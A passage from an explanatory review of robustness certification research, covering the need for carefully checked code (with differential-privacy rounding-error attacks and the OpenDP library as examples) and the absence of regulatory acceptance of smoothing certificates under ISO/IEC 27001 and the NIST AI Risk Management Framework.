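The software is another weak point. Cullen and colleagues describe certification research as far from ready for practical use and recommend open, carefully checked code. They point to differential privacy, where rounding errors in computer arithmetic allowed attacks on systems whose mathematics was correct. They cite OpenDP, a shared library whose developers check both the proofs and the code, as an example to follow.

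None of the studies discussed here reports that a safety standard or regulator accepts a smoothing certificate as evidence that a controller is safe. Cullen and colleagues refer to the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. Both call for continuous monitoring of many risks, and a certificate could be one item in such an assessment. Cullen and colleagues suggest that small organisations may satisfy an auditor just by recording their certificates, but cite no case of this.
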